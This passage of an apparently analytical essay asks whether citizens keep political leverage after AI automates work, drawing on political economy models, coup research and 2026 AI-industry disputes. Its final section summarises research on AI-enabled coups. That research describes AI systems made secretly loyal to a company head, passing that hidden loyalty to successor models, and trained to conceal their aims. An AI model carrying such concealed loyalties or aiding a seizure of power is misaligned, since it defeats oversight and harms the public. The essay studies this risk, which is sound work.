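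Gradual change gives voters time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. During the first industrial revolution, real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly, a period economic historians call Engels' Pause. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses it as a warning that workers without bargaining power can go a long time without sharing in growth. The comparison is imperfect because most British workers couldn't vote then, but like Ova's model, it is evidence against the idea that a slow transition is enough by itself.

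Anger doesn't necessarily lead to useful laws either. A leader who wins office by promising to protect people from AI might break that promise and keep using it. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* lists a coup as one way the public might be rescued, but a leader who took power that way would not owe their position to voters.

The transition argument is considerably stronger if AI replaces soldiers and police late. Voters will probably demand radical changes only once many of them have lost income, and they can back up that demand only while the state still needs human workers, police and soldiers. If AI replaces office workers ten years before it replaces soldiers, voters have about ten years in which they both want radical changes and have the power to press for them. If it replaces soldiers first, they may have no such period.

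### Why a good law might not last

Even if voters pass a generous tax on capital in time, a later government can repeal it once the public has lost its leverage. This is Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem, except that the public loses its leverage because of automation rather than the end of a crisis.

For the rejoinder to hold, someone must first make elections stop mattering, whether by money, manipulation or force. While elections still decide who governs, most voters have no reason to repeal the tax law that supports them. The law is therefore about as durable as the democracy around it. Today, if a party cuts benefits and loses office, its successor can restore them. In an AI-transformed economy, the public might never recover from such a loss.

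A small yearly risk of permanent loss can become a large one over decades. If, for illustration, there were a 2% chance each year that a government would permanently cancel the public's income, the chance of that income surviving fifty years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 95%.

Writing the entitlement into a constitution would help, because removing it would take more votes, but not much against a government that controlled the courts or ignored them. A stronger safeguard would make repeal damaging to the people who attempt it. The public could hold something that officials would have to take openly from millions of people, or something it could withhold in response. A basic income provides little of this protection, because a government could halve it in a single budget and people with no work to withhold would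 have little to bargain with.

A similar difficulty arises at the start. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), which proposes distributing AI equally, acknowledges that its plan would need a central organisation to build the system and then give up power over it. Voters would have to elect leaders who weren't interested in power, and there have been few such leaders. This is another reason to act while ambitious politicians still need broad support to win.

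### Owning a share of the machines

The simplest proposal is to spread ownership. Sam Altman has suggested putting shares in AI companies into a fund that would pay every American an income. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) proposes "Universal AI Dividends" for a similar purpose. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* thinks broad ownership would be harder to achieve than state ownership or a tax, since so few people own much capital now.

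If the state gave people shares they could sell, many would sell, and ownership would become concentrated again. If it banned sales, it would need managers to run the fund and vote the shares on the public's behalf, and a government could replace those managers. *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that a national fund would also do nothing for people in other countries whose jobs had gone to American AI.

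Shares have one advantage over benefits. If citizens and billionaires hold the same kind of property under the same laws, an elite that cancels the citizens' shares weakens the principle that protects its own. The protection is far from complete, because states have often robbed one group while respecting the property of others. According to thezvi, this has commonly happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power, which is what citizens with shares but no leverage would be.

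### Taxing AI use

Governments will need new taxes whatever they think of redistribution. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the owners' share of income, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when owners receive 40% of income, but only about 5% when they receive 95%.

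Irwin and colleagues would fill the gap with a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and produce, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that charge. It would apply only to final consumers' use, since taxing companies' use of AI as an input could discourage investment. Companies below a certain revenue would pay nothing. The money would go to the country where the customer was, so companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres, and poorer countries would get a share even if they had no AI companies of their own.

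The difficult part is counting the tokens, because an AI company could report too few or pass off one model as another. To prevent this, the cloud companies that run the models would check the reports against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now only inspection, the most intrusive method, would work. A company that ran an openly available model on its own computers would escape the cloud companies' checks unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

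The tax might also drive AI companies abroad or raise prices for people who can barely afford AI. The United States or China might block it. When European countries taxed digital services, the US government threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a large bloc such as the European Union could resist that pressure better than a single country.

One argument for taxing tokens rather than computation is that a more efficient model may do the same job with half the computation and so be taxed half as much. But the proposed token tax has much the same weakness. If the tax is a percentage of the price and efficiency halves the price, the revenue from each job halves too.

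The tax has a deeper limitation as a way to preserve citizens' leverage. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it before they lose all incentive to look after their people, but passing it early doesn't preserve that incentive. A state that relied on token taxes would need customers for AI, but rich customers would be enough. The proposal also covers only an economy where people are still the main consumers. Once AI systems both produce and consume most things, governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take each year, which brings back the fight over taxing wealth.

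### Computing power as a substitute for the strike

A more ambitious proposal is meant to give people back something they can withhold. The state would issue each citizen a unique key tied to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease. People could live partly on the rent, and they could switch off their portions together, as workers now go on strike. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes a shared key rather than a separate key for each citizen's portion.

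The technology is at least conceivable. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new cryptographic signature, mainly to disable smuggled chips. A citizen's key could supply the signature. But anyone who could rewrite the chip's software might be able to remove the check, and the engineers don't claim such locks are perfectly secure.

Organising a compute strike would be safer than organising a revolt, but it would involve some of the same free riding, so people would need something like a trade union. They would also need savings, since anyone who depended on the rent from their compute couldn't go without it for long. The law would have to keep leases short, because a citizen who had leased her portion for twenty years would have nothing to withhold until the lease ended.

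The scheme would also have to cover new chips. If citizens controlled 20% of all computing power and the total then doubled every year, with all the new chips in private hands, their share would fall below 1% within five years. Companies might build the new chips in countries without such a scheme.

Governments could keep some computing power in public hands instead. Europe's EuroHPC AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource already do this on a limited scale. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that public computing is necessary for democracy, but not sufficient without a theory of who should use it. It also warns that national AI programmes are prone to capture, because governments tend to give contracts to a few favoured national companies. Citizens' keys would avoid some of that danger by leaving the decisions to millions of people, though companies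 would still build and maintain the machines.

Neither arrangement deals with military force. A government would almost certainly exclude the computers that run its weapons from any scheme that let citizens switch computers off. A compute strike could then stop much of the economy but not the army, and the public would still rely on those in command not to use the army to take back the keys.

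## The case that divided elites will restrain one another

An army can seize the citizens' keys only if its commanders agree to try, and they may refuse. The people who own AI companies, hold office and command troops have different interests, and each group has reason to fear what another might do with unchecked power. They may preserve courts, elections and laws as protection against one another, and the public might then benefit even if none of them meant to help it. Pessimists usually treat the elite as a single actor instead, as does Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model, which has only a rich elite and a poor public.

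### New wealth that fears the state

Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that democracy tends to begin with people who have become rich without gaining political power. An unaccountable ruler can seize a factory as easily as a peasant's grain, but the factory owner has more to lose and more money to fight with. Their account centres on the newly rich's fear of rulers, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's centres on rulers' fear that the poor will take their wealth.

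Ansell and Samuels model a landed elite that governs, a business class, and everyone else. The landed elite taxes the others and provides no public services in return. Business owners can rebel at a cost c and win with probability p. If they win, they set the taxes, so rebellion pays when

p × (what they keep under their own government − what they keep under the old one) > c.

Suppose business owners earn 30 units a year, the landed elite takes 40% of that, and their own government would take 10%. Ignoring public services, victory is worth 9 units a year to them. If rebelling costs 3 units, they need a better than one-in-three chance of winning. If their income doubles to 60 and the cost stays the same, they need only a better than one-in-six chance. Ansell and Samuels assume that wealth also improves their chance of winning. A landed elite that recognizes this may concede without a fight.

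To test the idea, they estimated how likely an autocracy was to become a democracy in a given year, using records from 1850 to 1993. They counted a country as democratic once half of its adult men could vote. Moving from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of income inequality made a transition to democracy four to six times more likely. The same move in rural inequality, their measure of how far large landowners dominated the countryside, made it eight to twelve times less likely. Britain's income Gini was 0.51 in 1867, when Parliament extended the vote. China's was only 0.24 in 1880, because nearly everyone was poor.

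In Ansell and Samuels's strictest test, which compared each country only with itself and removed the effect of worldwide waves of democratisation, the effects of both kinds of inequality were no longer statistically significant. That test dropped a third of the cases, so it may have had too little data to detect an effect. But it leaves open the possibility that something other than inequality set countries like Britain apart. Income inequality also made moves to partial democracy more likely but barely affected moves straight to full democracy.

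The theory implies that if wealth comes from AI, owners outside an autocrat's circle will press for courts and a legislature that can protect their companies. In a democracy, they should defend the existing institutions, since a president who can ignore judges can also seize a data centre. Ansell and Samuels found no sign that income inequality makes democracies collapse. That finding is only mildly reassuring, because Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than any country has on record.

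A more serious difficulty is that AI might enrich only a few thousand people. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels stress that the inequality they link to democracy came from the growth of whole classes, including business owners, the middle class and industrial workers, and not only from the rich pulling further away. A ruler can satisfy a few thousand people privately, with contracts and tax exemptions, without giving them a parliament.

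Owners of data centres might also come to resist democracy, as landowners did, because they can't easily move a data centre once it is built.

### Factions that gain from a wider vote

Part of an elite may want more people to vote even if it fears neither the ruler nor a popular revolt. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with favours, and that members of the elite who miss out would prefer a government that provides useful public services.

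In their simplest example, a country has 100 citizens with one unit of money each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. The government could tax away all the money and build a water system worth 3 units to every citizen. But a party that promises the water system will lose to a party that promises slightly more than 3 units in cash to 33 of the voters and nothing to anybody else, including the other 17 voters. If all 100 citizens can vote, 33 bribed voters are no longer a majority, so both parties promise the water system. Most of the elite are then almost as well off as before, and the 17 are much better off. If nobody knows in advance who will miss out on the cash, the whole elite should want the wider vote.

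The argument fails if government only hands out money. Lizzeri and Persico prove that the elite would then unanimously oppose extending the vote, because every new voter claims part of a fixed sum.

An AI-transformed economy could push the elite towards that position. If rich households have machines to clean their water, treat their illnesses and guard their homes, public services are worth less to them. In the example, if the water system were worth only 1.5 units to each citizen, the 50 voters would do better to keep the vote to themselves and share out the 100 units, at an average of 2 each. Extending the vote also hurts the elite if there are so many new voters that it loses more to their claims than it gains from better government. This could well happen, since owners of AI would presumably be a tiny minority.

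Owners might still value some public goods. In 1838 the statistician William Farr warned that epidemics in London's poor East End did not stay there, and an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control would endanger the rich too. An owner who wanted the state to prevent such disasters might value an electorate that also cared about preventing them. That would be a reason to support voters who want safety regulation, but not those who want a basic income.

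Lizzeri and Persico's evidence comes from nineteenth-century Britain. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This pattern fits a demand for public goods better than a demand for redistribution. But the evidence comes from one country, and its cities were growing so fast that they might have needed sewers regardless of who could vote. Lizzeri and Persico accept that pressure from below also played a part.

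Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* could test the claim better because the share of men who could vote in town elections varied from place to place. It followed 150 English and Welsh towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending on public goods such as sewers was highest where about half of adult men could vote. Where more could vote, it was lower, by up to a quarter of the typical town's spending. It also grew more slowly in towns where national reforms had added poor voters than in towns where they hadn't. So giving the middle class the vote increased spending on public goods, as Lizzeri and Persico would expect, but extending the vote to the poor reduced it.

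Chapman attributes this to poor voters needing food more than drains. Town councils couldn't legally provide welfare, so voting for low taxes was the only way for these voters to keep more cash. People without wages might likewise prefer cash to spending on AI safety or scientific research. If so, the owners would get less of what they wanted from a wide franchise, and fewer of them would have reason to defend it.

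### Counter-elites

Rivalry among elites can also provide leaders for discontented people. The American scholar Peter Turchin argues that states break down when most people's living standards stagnate while too many ambitious people compete for too few positions at the top. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who use popular grievances to lead a rebellion. "Elite" here includes educated professionals as well as owners and high officials. Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, applies the theory to AI in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He expects AI to replace lawyers, programmers, analysts and finance workers, creating a large group with a grievance and the skills to organise.

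Heath cites a finding by Turchin and the sociologist Jack Goldstone that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered a political collapse, such as a civil war or revolution. The figure comes from a comparison of historical cases, and it is probably too high if historians recognise such a predicament more readily when it ended badly. A collapse also doesn't necessarily benefit the public, because a counter-elite that wins may become the new elite.

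The theory's most useful prediction for an AI-transformed economy is that owners may face the greatest danger early. Professionals may lose their positions well before machines replace soldiers, so owners could face their most capable opponents while crowds can still threaten them. The danger would later fade. Counter-elites are a threat because they have contacts in the army, the government and business, and a lawyer who last worked ten years ago has fewer of those. They also need followers with some power of their own, and if crowds cannot beat a robot army, a talented leader probably would not change that.

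Divisions among elites do not always protect democracy. Heath points to developing countries where rival factions turned public institutions against one another to capture the spoils of the state, and he fears that factions in rich democracies will be tempted to do the same.

### The AI industry in 2026

The heads of the AI companies are now rich and powerful enough that their behavior offers a rough test of these ideas, and in 2026 they disagreed in public. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and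 that the United States try to coordinate with China.

His rivals mostly agreed with him. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed the call. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement among the major companies. The opposition came from government, where President Trump said that no regulation was needed, according to *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026).

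The agreement was harder to find once Amodei proposed the outline of a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced systems. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was steering regulation to its own advantage. People with very different politics share the suspicion. Noah warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Karpf pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it.

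Another dispute broke out in late November, over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people inside Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over some decision-making, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

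Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei also accused rival chiefs of speaking in slogans. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin.

These quarrels gave the public information that a united industry might have withheld. But Altman's warning did not stop Anthropic from doing anything, and Amodei's proposals bind nobody else unless a government enacts them. To show that elites restrain one another, the optimist needs cases in which one of them blocks another rather than only criticizing it.

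Employees come closest to providing some restraint. Fried and Mills (2026) write in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of leading researchers has repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and that any deal executives make with the government or with one another may need the researchers' approval. Amodei describes how recruits can influence several companies at once. When they choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

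Researchers have leverage because good ones are scarce, and AI may change that. The Straits Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Writing code isn't the same as directing research, so researchers still have leverage, but it comes from their ability to withhold work, and they could lose that before most other workers do.

### Who rules, and what the public is owed

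The 2026 disputes were mainly about who should control AI and how fast it should develop. None of Amodei's five principles for legislation concerns taxes or incomes, nor does the argument over handing decisions to machines.

In June, Amodei suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income from taxes on "relevant companies" or from a higher capital gains tax. Altman has proposed taxing capital for the same purpose. The two are fierce competitors, but their proposals roughly agree on what the public is owed, and both are fairly generous. But neither man has had to offer more than the other to win the public's support. They may not have to keep these offers, so the commitment problem applies however generous the offers are.

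An argument about who rules could still matter more than one about money, because whoever rules will later decide about the money. The June essay contains some evidence for Ansell and Samuels. Amodei wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. He also wants a ban on using such weapons against Americans at home, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. As the theory predicts, the head of a fast-growing company is asking for limits on the state, and those limits would also protect ordinary citizens. He also warns about companies like his own, citing the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state, and writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

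Executives also share an interest in how the public reacts if something goes wrong. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October Axios report that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for "a public and political revolt" after a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack. They were also trying to influence the laws that would follow by educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, these leaders still think public anger can hurt them. It also suggests that rivals may prepare for that anger in much the same way.

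### Why rivals might still leave the public out

Elites who disagree about much else can still agree to keep taxes low. Heath observes that elites have generally blocked attempts to tax the wealthy because elites dominate the state, and Lizzeri and Persico's proof gives a reason to expect unanimity when redistribution is the only issue. But agreement is not inevitable, since an oil company might welcome a tax on AI companies, and a chip-maker might prefer a tax on models to a tax on chips. Such conflicts help the public as long as wealth comes from different sources. They would presumably weaken if, as Trammell and Patel expect, nearly all income came to depend on robots and computers.

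One competitor might also win outright. Suppose the leading AI company has 40% of the industry's total capability and its rivals together have 60%. If the leader doubles its capability every six months and the rivals double theirs every nine, the leader will overtake their combined total in less than eleven months. AI that improves itself could produce a gap in growth rates like this. A speed limit on AI development might therefore preserve the balance of power as well as safety if it binds everyone, but would destroy that balance if it binds only the followers. The balance would also end if one faction used armed force to seize the state.

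The most damaging objection is that even if elites stay divided, they may have no reason to include the public. Ansell and Samuels call the masses "politically inert" in their basic model. When they add a joint rebellion by business owners and the masses, the owners face a trade-off, because the masses make victory more likely but will vote for higher taxes afterwards.

For example, suppose the owners have a 40% chance of winning alone, which would be worth 18 units to them, and a 70% chance of winning if they share power with the public, which would be worth 12. The alliance is worth 8.4 units on average and going alone is worth 7.2, so the owners choose the alliance. Now suppose robot armies decide the fighting, and the public's help raises the owners' chance of winning by only five percentage points, to 45%. The alliance is then worth 5.4 units on average, less than the 7.2 from going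 alone, so the owners leave the public out.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why rulers gave up power voluntarily and, like Kulveit and colleagues, points to their need for soldiers and educated workers. European governments passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Once AI has ended those needs, rival elites could divide power among themselves, as barons and kings did for centuries, without the rest of the population gaining much.

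Elections are the best reason to believe that division among elites will help the public. While elections decide who governs, a faction that wants office needs the votes of millions of people who don't belong to it, and it can offer them a share of a rival's wealth. AI companies and their investors already fund rival super PACs, US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, which at least suggests that they value votes. But this makes the argument depend on the democratic institutions it was meant to protect.

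### How many centres of power it takes

A centre of power is independent only if it can refuse to cooperate with the others and survive. Two independent centres are the minimum, but they are a poor safeguard because one may defeat the other, or they may make a deal that leaves no other centre to oppose them. With three or more, the others can combine against the strongest unless it is stronger than all of them together. At least one centre must also need something the public can provide.

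Collusion gets harder as the number of power centres grows. If each centre had a 20% chance of breaking with the others to seek public support, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of centres. That is 36% with two, 67% with five and 89% with ten. But the formula holds only if the decisions are independent. If five AI companies all need the same government's permission to release a model, one official may be able to pressure all five into cooperating.

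The United States meets the minimum in late 2026. Several AI companies compete, their researchers can still leave, and Congress, the courts, the states and the armed forces don't all answer to one person. Mergers, a runaway lead for one company, or a president who could ignore the courts would reduce the number of independent centres of power. Some safety measures could reduce it too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and he wants democracies to control the supply of advanced chips. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. Without them, a president with those powers could decide which AI companies survived.

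## The case that armies threaten the elites they serve

Unlike the other institutions that can restrain an elite, the armed forces can also replace it. An armed force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a figure cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

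An elite with a robot army might still have to fear whoever commanded the army, even if, as pessimists argue, it would have nothing to fear from crowds. If that danger is large enough, the elite may do better to share its wealth with the public than to suppress it by force.

### Why rulers fear their own soldiers

Police and secret services carry out most everyday repression. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, Svolik (2012) points out that these forces lack the people, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of tens of thousands. Only soldiers can do that, and the same resources also let them turn on the ruler. Security agencies pose a milder version of the problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models agents who use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

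Tunisia's presidents kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics to reduce the threat it posed to them, accepting that this left them more exposed to popular revolt. When some soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, President Habib Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed his defence minister. The policy lasted for decades, but when protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army chief refused to help and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled abroad.

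Cuban governments in the 1930s relied so heavily on the army to keep order that it could choose the president. President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. Congress impeached him in 1936 at the request of the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, because its members expected a coup if they refused.

Between these extremes, Svolik says, rulers and armies bargain by threatening and testing each other, and sometimes one of them goes too far. In 1998 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was popular enough to force his army chief to resign. A year later, when he was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next one, and the army deposed him. Data on military interventions fit this account. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) finds that armies are most likely to intervene when the threat from the masses is neither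 very small nor very large.

Acemoglu and Robinson's models of revolution assume that soldiers carry out the elite's wishes, as do most arguments about robot armies. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*. In their model, a rich elite can allow democracy or build an army to prevent it. If it builds one, it can pay the soldiers enough to deter a coup, or pay them little and risk one. The elite accepts democracy when inequality is modest, because voters then won't tax it heavily, or when repression would probably fail. It represses when inequality is high and the army is effective. Automation would probably produce both conditions, so this part of the model supports the pessimists.

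The cost of keeping soldiers loyal helps the elite's opponents. The elite must pay each soldier at least what he could expect to gain from a coup, which depends on the chance of success and on how much a military government could take. Income from oil or another natural resource gives the elite more to protect and more to pay soldiers with, but it also increases what soldiers could gain from a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues find that additional resource income makes repression more likely if the army is large, because each soldier's share of that gain is then small. If the army is small, the additional income may not make repression more likely.

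An automated economy would resemble an oil state, since whoever seized it wouldn't need many workers to cooperate. If the army had only a few dozen human commanders, each could hope for an enormous share of what they seized. The danger to the elite might therefore be greatest when machines have replaced nearly all the soldiers but a few people still give the orders.

### Whether the dilemma is real

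McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the old ruler's enemies. If he can't defeat them, he won't keep power for long.

In their model, loyalty brings a general a benefit b, where ruling the country himself would be worth 1. A coup succeeds with probability s and costs him k to attempt. The army must also defeat a threat from outside the government, which may be a foreign invader or a domestic rebellion, and it does so with probability q. The general can expect qb from loyalty and qs − k from a coup, so he attempts a coup only if

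q(s − b) > k.

Suppose a coup has an 80% chance of success, loyalty is worth 0.3 and attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by 0.2. The general will rebel only if the army has a better than 40% chance of defeating the threat. He rebels if that chance is 90% but stays loyal if it is 30%, because he would probably lose the country soon after taking it.

The ruler can make a coup less attractive by giving the army fewer resources or by choosing a general from a group that already does well under her rule. McMahon and Slantchev prove that she can always prevent a coup if she knows how serious the threat is, though sometimes only by leaving the army weaker than she would like. Coups occur in their model only when the general knows more about the threat than she does. She may then overestimate the threat and build an army strong enough to overthrow her, or underestimate it and keep a loyal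 army that may lose.

The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. In a correction to their article, McMahon and Slantchev credit Piplani and Talmadge with finding that coups are less likely in wartime. The model predicts this, since nobody doubts the threat once a war is under way, but it could also be because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to seize the capital. Svolik agrees that a grave threat makes an open coup unlikely, but his reason should comfort rulers much less. He argues that the army doesn't need a coup because the ruler already gives it whatever it demands.

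If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a robot army that made revolt hopeless would give its commanders less reason to be loyal, because the country would be easy to hold after a coup. In the example, q would rise towards 100%, and the coup would become more attractive. The ruler could respond by keeping the army weak, as Tunisia's presidents did, if a weak army could still control the public and deter foreign enemies. She would also have to know how strong the army was. The model assumes that she does, but a software update might make a robot army much more capable without adding any machines she could count.

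### Why small forces can seize large states

Coups often succeed with far fewer soldiers than the plotters would need to take the country by fighting. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every coup attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most officers want to be on the winning side, and many also fear starting a civil war. If they believe the plotters have won, they stop resisting, which allows the plotters to win.

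Suppose an officer gains 10 from backing the winning side, loses 50 from backing the losing side, and gets satisfaction worth 5 from standing by the government. Without that satisfaction, he would join the plotters as soon as he thought they had a better than 50% chance of winning. With it, he would join at about 54%. When the penalty for backing the loser is this severe, his own political views hardly affect his choice.

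Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. This is why plotters so often go to the radio station first, and why coups usually involve little bloodshed. Singh's book *Seizing Power* also covers the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed even though the top commanders supported it.

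In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that Singh overstates the importance of controlling information. Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in 2016 and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages going out, but loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested them. Controlling what people hear clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will obey.

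In Singh's account, the public plays little part in coups. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that plotters gave civilians very little thought and that coups were no more likely to fail against governments that were probably popular. Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026) goes further, with a theoretical model in which only arms, command and closeness to power matter, so adding people to a coup contributes nothing.

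Recent coups, by contrast, often seem to have public support. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025, often with citizens supporting them in the streets. According to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature*, nearly every successful coup of the past two decades had some support outside the military. But the institute's figures leave out failed coups, so they can't show that support makes success more likely. Singh also notes that opportunists celebrate any winner while the losers' supporters keep quiet, which makes successful coups look more popular than they were.

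Established democracies rarely have coups. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that governments between stable democracy and stable dictatorship are the most vulnerable, especially in poor countries that have had coups before. Elections themselves do not seem to protect a country, because in his earlier statistics democracies as a whole were no less prone to coup attempts than other governments. He suggests that established states may have more legitimacy or be better at discovering plots, but says nobody knows which explanation is right.

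### When repression pays

Some illustrative figures show how the danger of a coup becomes an objection to the pessimists. Suppose an elite has an income of 100. Making concessions to the public would cost it 30 and leave it with 70. Repression would cost only 5, but it carries a chance c that the army will seize power and the elite will lose everything. On average, repression leaves the elite with 95(1 − c), so it pays only if

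95(1 − c) > 70,

which means that c must be below about 26%.

That treats the decision as a single gamble. If the risk returns every year, and the elite values next year's income at 95% of this year's, repression is the better choice only if the yearly risk is below about 2%. Singh says there were around ten coup attempts a year during the Cold War, about half of them successful. With 120 to 160 independent countries for much of that period, the average country had a 3 or 4% chance each year of losing its government to a coup. At that rate, the elite in the example would do better to make concessions, but in an established state, where the risk is much lower, it would do better to repress.

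The result depends heavily on the assumption that a coup leaves the elite with nothing. In a simplified version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues have a military government tax the rich at the same rate as a democracy would. If the elite would keep 70 after a coup, repression could turn out no worse than concessions, and it would be the better choice at any risk of a coup short of certainty. If the elite would keep 35, repression would be better at any risk below about 42%. Some elites have welcomed coups. Peru's upper classes had long distrusted the army, but they backed Colonel Sánchez Cerro's seizure of power in the early 1930s because they feared a revolutionary movement more.

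Full automation might make the original assumption more realistic. A junta in an ordinary economy has some reason to leave business owners in place, since it needs people who know how to run their companies. If machines ran the companies, the junta could seize those companies and lose little.

The elite could also pay its commanders to stay loyal. Suppose a coup had a 50% chance of success and would let the commanders take 60 of the elite's 100 units of income each year, while failure would leave them with nothing. They could expect 30 a year from attempting it, so the elite would have to pay them about 30 in total, whether there were five commanders or fifty. Adding the 5 for repression brings the bill to about 35, which is more than concessions would cost. If the coup had only a 20% chance of success, the commanders would need about 12 and the bill would be 17, making repression cheaper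 than concessions. Fear of execution would presumably reduce the payment further.

These figures assume that the public could win concessions worth 30. If automation made revolt so unlikely to succeed that people would settle for 3, the elite would not choose repression even with a perfectly loyal army, because 3 is less than 5. The danger of a coup can therefore lead an elite to make concessions, but those concessions may be small.

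### What AI does to the risk

The most detailed study of AI's effect on coups is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as military research and political strategy. Opinions differed widely on whether and when such systems would arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such systems are probable enough to be worth studying, and expect them to make coups more likely, even in established democracies.

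The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. A coup today requires some soldiers to take part and others not to resist, and mature democracies are safe from coups largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of one another. If a leader could replace those soldiers with machines he alone controlled, he wouldn't have to persuade anyone. He also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest stood aside.

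The machines might also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, for example, could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which could pass that loyalty on to its successors until it reached the army. By 2025, researchers had trained AI systems to conceal their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects more capable systems to hide such aims better, though it acknowledges that detection methods will also improve.

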